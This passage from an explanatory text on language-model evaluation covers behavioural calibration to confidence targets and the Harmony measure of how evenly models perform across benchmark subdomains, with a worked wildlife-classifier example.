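A confidence target only helps if models act on it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without a significant loss of precision, for both ordinary and reasoning models. Instructions have some effect, but these results don't show that models can follow a numerical target.

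Testers can check this property, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, by asking the same questions with several targets. As the target rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a model that follows it should answer fewer questions, and at 0.9 at least nine in ten of its answers should be right. If it answers the same questions at every target, the instruction is having no effect, and the penalised score depends mostly on how often the model guesses by default. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models have reasonably accurate confidence on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they may often have the information needed to follow the target. Open questions are harder because a model can phrase a right answer in many ways.

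### Averages over subdomains

Language-model benchmarks usually mix many topics, so a single score can hide poor performance on one of them, whether the score is plain accuracy or subtracts penalties. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes Harmony, a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains.

They group questions by how similar the model's predicted probabilities are, which yields between 2 and 20 subdomains. Let w_i be the share of questions in subdomain i, a_i the accuracy there, μ the overall accuracy and k the number of subdomains. Each subdomain gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average:

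p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j, where K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

The bandwidth b depends on how much the accuracies typically vary. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, divided by its maximum:

Harmony = −Σ p_i ln(p_i) / ln(k)

Harmony ranges from 0, when one subdomain has all the weight, to 1, when the weights are equal. If deer and lynx are the subdomains at the new wildlife sites, deer have 99% of the weight and Harmony is 0.08. This low value is a clear sign that the 94.1% accuracy could be misleading.

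But Harmony can also mislead. If the classifier were right on 94.1% of the photographs of each animal, overall accuracy would match its accuracy on both, yet Harmony would be only 0.29 because there are so many more deer. Two subdomains of equal size always have a Harmony of 1, however different their accuracies, because both accuracies are equally far from the average. With 500 photographs of each animal and accuracies of 98% and 20%, for example, the average would be 59% and Harmony would be 1.

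Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. Harmony differed substantially between benchmarks, and it tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was lower (correlation −0.785). The pattern was similar when they grouped questions by their text instead of by the model's predictions, so it doesn't depend on one way of defining the subdomains.

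They then removed questions that were too similar to others, which usually raised Harmony. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a biomedical benchmark, and the shifts were often statistically significant. The wildlife example shows how this can happen. Removing 900 of the 950 deer photographs while keeping deer recall the same would lower accuracy from 94.1% to 59%, which is the balanced accuracy, even with the same classifier.

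The comparison somewhat exaggerates how fragile uneven benchmarks are, because the researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony. They analyse the effect of the pruning rate separately. A shift in accuracy also doesn't show which mix of questions is right. A hospital whose staff mostly ask about one subdomain might learn more from the original PubMedQA score than from the rebalanced one. Accuracies for each subdomain would let the hospital apply its own weights, provided no subdomain is as small as the class of two investor answers described earlier.
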